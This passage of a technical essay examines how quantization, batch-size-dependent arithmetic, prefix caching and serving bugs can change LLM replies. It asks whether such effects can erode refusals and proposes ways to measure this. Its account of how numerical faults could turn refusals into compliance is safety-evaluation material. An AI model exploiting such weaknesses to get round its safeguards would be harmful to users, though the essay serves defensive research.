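Even a clear change in the component might not cause the drop in refusals. To test this, researchers could run the quantized model and reset the component to its 16-bit value for each prompt, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If refusals return, the lost component was responsible. If they don't, the damage is probably in later layers or outside this direction. Putting the quantized value into the 16-bit model would show whether that change alone is enough to stop refusals. Both tests need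 a control that makes an equally large change in a random direction.

Researchers have carried out parts of this programme for other kinds of rounding. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies 3-bit rounding of the KV cache, the stored attention data that lets software avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. The rounding error along the refusal direction was 7.50 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.91 in a Mistral model. Most of this gap reflects Qwen's larger total error, 131.7 compared with 29.2 for Mistral. The share of the error along the refusal direction differed less, at 5.7% for Qwen and 3.1% for Mistral.

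The researchers also intervened at one critical layer of Qwen. Rounding the channels without unusually large values changed the outcome for 50.0% of prompts, while rounding a random 5% of channels changed it for 6.2%. They conclude that it matters which channels are rounded, not only how many. But channels without unusually large values are normally the great majority, so a fair test would compare groups of equal size.

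Sathyanarayanan and Xu used a better-matched control, replacing the rounding error in the activations with random noise of the same size. When the largest activations were not treated before rounding, the rounding error damaged a model's ability to find information in its context far more than the noise did, because rounding turns every value smaller than half a step into zero. If a signal consists of 0.4 in each of 100 dimensions and the step is 1, rounding deletes the whole signal, whereas random errors would largely cancel when a later layer adds up the dimensions. Spreading the largest values over all dimensions before rounding made the error behave much more like noise.

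They then traced the damage in three models by swapping activations between runs. The damage passed through a few dozen attention heads, but no single head accounted for it, and keeping those heads at 8 bits did not repair it. If refusal failures are also spread across many components, resetting one component at one layer may bring back only some refusals, and researchers would have to restore several layers together to find the rest of the cause.

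## The same weights on different hardware and serving software

Quantization rounds the weights once, before the model runs. Chips also round during every forward pass, because they store each intermediate result with a limited number of digits. Two servers can round these results differently, so they can produce different replies even when they load identical weights at the same precision.

### Why the order of addition matters

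Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. From left to right, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

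Every matrix multiplication in a transformer involves long sums. To keep all parts of a chip busy, software may split a sum into pieces, add up each piece separately and then combine the results. In the example, splitting the sum into "1000" and "4 + 4" changes the result from 1000 to 1010. The split can depend on the chip, the kernel (the small program that performs one operation on the chip) and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together).

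Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model's outputs vary because batch size affects the arithmetic in the forward pass. It disputes the common explanation that the variation there comes from a chip's cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave results identical to the last bit, but multiplying a single row alone gave different numbers from multiplying it along with 2,047 other rows. On a busy server, the batch size changes with other users' traffic, so the same request can go through different arithmetic a minute later.

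### From the last digit to a different sentence

These differences are usually too small to change which token is most likely. A change of 0.03 won't reorder two tokens with logits of 8 and 5, but it can reorder two with logits of 5.02 and 5.00. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply may differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero (greedy decoding). This setting always selects the most probable token, so in theory it should give the same text every time. The lab got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

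The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the batch-invariant version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for the serving program SGLang.

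Changing the precision causes larger numerical differences, but the texts also diverge at near-ties between candidate tokens. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examined 59 prompts whose replies diverged between precisions. In 24 of them, the two replies differed in length, once by 236 tokens. Recomputing only the logits in 32-bit arithmetic increased agreement by 36 percentage points in one model but not at all in another.

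*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all significantly change a model's replies under greedy decoding. It found that reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small early change can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer.

When a model picks tokens at random instead, a rounding difference shifts the probabilities only slightly, and most of the variation comes from the random choice. The greedy experiments remove that randomness, so they show the effect of the arithmetic.

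### Reusing earlier work in an agent

An agent that uses software tools sends its whole conversation to the server again at every step. Prefix caching saves time by reusing the attention keys and values already computed for the earlier part. This would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but the reused numbers may come from different kernels or batch shapes than a fresh computation would use.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 tool-use tasks, or episodes, each with about ten requests on average. The experiments used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so batches of other users' requests played no part. With the cache off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations, including the probability of every one of 277,280 tokens. Turning the cache on changed many episodes. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp:

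| Weight format | Episodes changed, first test | Episodes changed, average of ten task orders | Typical change in the gap between the top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 36.2% | 37.4% | 0.028 |
| Q8_0 | 61.3% | 59.5% | 0.10 |
| Q4_K_M | 75.0% | 82.5% | 0.16 |
| Q3_K_M | 77.5% | 77.1% | 0.14 |

An episode counts as changed if any token or the number of requests differs, so the model may still do the same job in a changed episode. The 16-bit figure also depends on the software. In vLLM, caching changed 62.5% of episodes for the same model at 16 bits.

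The measurements suggest that quantization increases these changes by making the numerical differences larger rather than by creating more near-ties. About 0.6% of tokens had a gap below 0.1 logits in every format, but using the cache changed the gap several times as much in the quantized versions.

A further control separated the effect of the rounded weights from that of the software running them. It converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, keeping their rounded values almost exactly, and ran them through the ordinary 16-bit kernels. Caching then changed 33.4% of episodes, compared with 81.9% for the 4-bit version on the same task orders. Most of the extra sensitivity therefore comes from the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights. Its kernels for these weights also round the activations to 8 bits and switch methods when a call covers more than eight tokens. The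 experiment did not establish which matters more.

This control also matters for safety tests that only simulate quantization. With caching off, the converted model and the 4-bit version still behaved differently on 62 of 80 episodes, although their weights were nearly identical. Varshney's test of the refusal direction simulated rounding the weights, so its result may not hold exactly for a 4-bit model in a particular serving program.

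The reply can also depend on what the server did earlier. llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations. Repeating the same workload on the same server changed 31 of 80 episodes with this cache on, but only one with it off. In a separate test, every reply was reproducible when the experimenters restored the same cache state before each request. A developer who has the prompt, weights and settings behind a harmful reply may therefore be unable to reproduce it without the cache state.

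### Different text and unchanged accuracy

On school mathematics problems, the cache changed many replies but few answers. In a run of 500 problems with the 4-bit model, 45.4% of replies differed with and without the cache, while the number of correct answers rose from 453 without it to 459 with it. Nine answers changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

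*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same pattern in vLLM on five sets of 200 mathematics problems. Caching changed 34–47% of the texts, but the average change in accuracy was small compared with the variation between sets. The paper points out that a net change near zero can hide the fact that some answers improved and others got worse.

The tool-use tasks can't show whether caching affects an agent's success, because the models solved too few of them, between 1.2% and 18.8%. Across all ten configurations, the agent succeeded with the cache on but failed with it off in 12 episodes, and the reverse happened in seven.

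### Training in one program and serving with another

Reinforcement learning provides another comparison, between the program that generates replies and the one that computes weight updates. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured an average KL divergence of 0.0008 nats per token between the two when replies were generated with standard 16-bit vLLM. Over 500 tokens this adds up to 0.4 nats, at which Pinsker's inequality allows an event's probability to differ between the two programs by up to 45 percentage points.

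The average also hides some large differences at single tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows a sentence from Qwen3-8B where the serving program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program gave a higher probability to a colon and a new line. In a training run on a smaller model, the two programs' probabilities for some tokens differed by a factor of about 2.7 (a difference of nearly 1 in log probability).

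To test whether such differences matter, the same paper introduces VeXact, a serving program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. It compares training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with VeXact and with vLLM. With vLLM, the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while with VeXact it kept improving and reached 0.534.

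This collapse happened during training, when each numerical error can influence the next weight update and the effects accumulate over hundreds of steps. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so it would not necessarily fail in the same way on a new server.

But part of the explanation does concern transfer, because the training program computes updates that improve the model in its own arithmetic, and some of this improvement may not appear in the serving program. In the first ten steps of a test with a smaller model, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none when VeXact was used. Developers who use reinforcement learning to teach refusals should therefore measure the refusals in the software that will serve users.

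An average KL divergence can miss the start of such a failure. In one common training set-up, KL estimates stayed close to those of the VeXact run for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. Developers can reduce the problem without matching the two programs exactly. Thinking Machines Lab found that a standard correction for the difference in probabilities prevented a collapse in its training run, as did making the two programs identical.

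### Faults in a live service

Rounding differences change individual replies in various ways, but a software fault can change many of them in the same way. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025. Anthropic serves Claude on chips made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and aims for the same quality on each.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, which came after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The second fault came from a wrong setting on Google's chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been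 very unlikely, so a reply in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault is closest to the numerical effects above. Some steps in choosing the next token ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could rank different tokens as most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the top token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug, this time in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and it could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on.

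A fault like this could affect safety much more than ordinary rounding does. Suppose a token that begins a refusal has a probability of 97%, one that begins compliance has 2%, and the others share 1%. If the software drops the top token and rescales the rest, the model starts to comply 67% of the time. The effect would be weaker if several likely tokens could begin a refusal. Anthropic gives no figures for refusals or harmful replies, so we can't tell from its account whether anything like this happened.

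Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users reported. The company attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes and partly to noise in the evaluations. It now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, because a test on a separate installation would not have revealed the misdirected requests.

### Audits of hosted models

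Outsiders can't inspect a provider's software, but they can compare its replies with those of the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from both sources and calculate

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 · S(P, Q)

Here P is the reference model and Q is the hosted one. S is the average similarity of two replies to the same prompt, measured by the number of positions where their characters match. If P and Q are the same, replies from different sources are as similar as replies from one source, and D is zero apart from sampling error.

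In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine providers. They used 20 or 25 prompts per task and an average of ten replies per prompt. A version passed if its replies were consistent with those of the published weights run at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed. Replies from one of these, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, differed from those of the published weights about as much as replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

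The test can't identify the cause of a failure, which might be quantization, a hidden watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting. Only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that could affect the replies. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, since the test often misses small differences, such as between 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose hosted models all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the research before publication. Providers have replaced much of their software and many of their models since the summer of 2024, so the failure rate applies only to that period.

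Customers can also choose a host by price. OpenRouter passes each request to one of several companies hosting the same model, and it can pick the cheapest, which may run the model at lower precision. Tests of whether lower precision hurts a model's performance have had mixed results. Migdał (2026), in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, ran a model locally and found that a 4-bit version matched the 16-bit original on a programming benchmark for agents, while a 1-bit version scored near chance on difficult science questions. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, from the newsletter collectgarbage, compared hosted versions of GLM 5.2 and found that quantized ones used 6% more tokens per problem, and that some replies ran on until they reached the length limit. Their output distributions were also distinguishable. A second model, which its developer had trained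 to run at 4 bits, seemed much more consistent across providers.

Task success would not reveal a loss of refusals in any case, as Kadadekar's audit of quantized models showed.

### Refusals at a near-tie

Thinking Machines Lab, Gao and colleagues, and *Same Request, Different Answer* did not count refusals or harmful replies, so their results do not show how often a different batch size, cache state or serving program turns a refusal into compliance.

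The prefix-caching measurements suggest which requests are most at risk of a changed response. In the 4-bit model, the token changed at 14 of 33 positions where the gap between the top two logits was between 0.03 and 0.1, but at none of the 8,038 positions where the gap was above 3. If the first token of a refusal leads by that much, a change in caching will probably not alter it. If the model is almost equally likely to refuse or answer, a change in caching could switch the outcome. These positions come from tool-use tasks, however, so the same gaps may not be equally stable for refusals or under other changes. A model that reasons at length before deciding also has many earlier near-ties where a different token could change its reasoning.

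Indirect evidence suggests that a refusal rate can stay steady while the text changes a lot. Kadadekar ran Q4_K_M models in llama.cpp, and their refusal rates, as scored by the judge, stayed within 3 points of the original models' rates. That comparison changed the weights as well as the arithmetic, a bigger change than turning on a cache. However, a refusal rate can stay the same even when the model refuses different requests.

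Gao and colleagues' method could detect this with a different measure of similarity. They note that the similarity can depend on whether each reply passes some automatic check. Suppose it is 1 when both replies are refusals and 0 otherwise. If the reference refuses a prompt with probability p and the hosted model with probability q, then

D = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

For example, the reference might refuse one prompt 90% of the time and another 50%, while the hosted model does the reverse. Both have an average refusal rate of 70%, but D is 0.16 for each prompt. To measure the effect of batch size alone, researchers could send the same harmful requests to one server at several batch sizes, keeping the weights, cache state and decoding settings fixed. Repeated runs at a single batch size would show how much results vary when batch size stays the same. With batch-invariant kernels, any difference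 between batch sizes should disappear.
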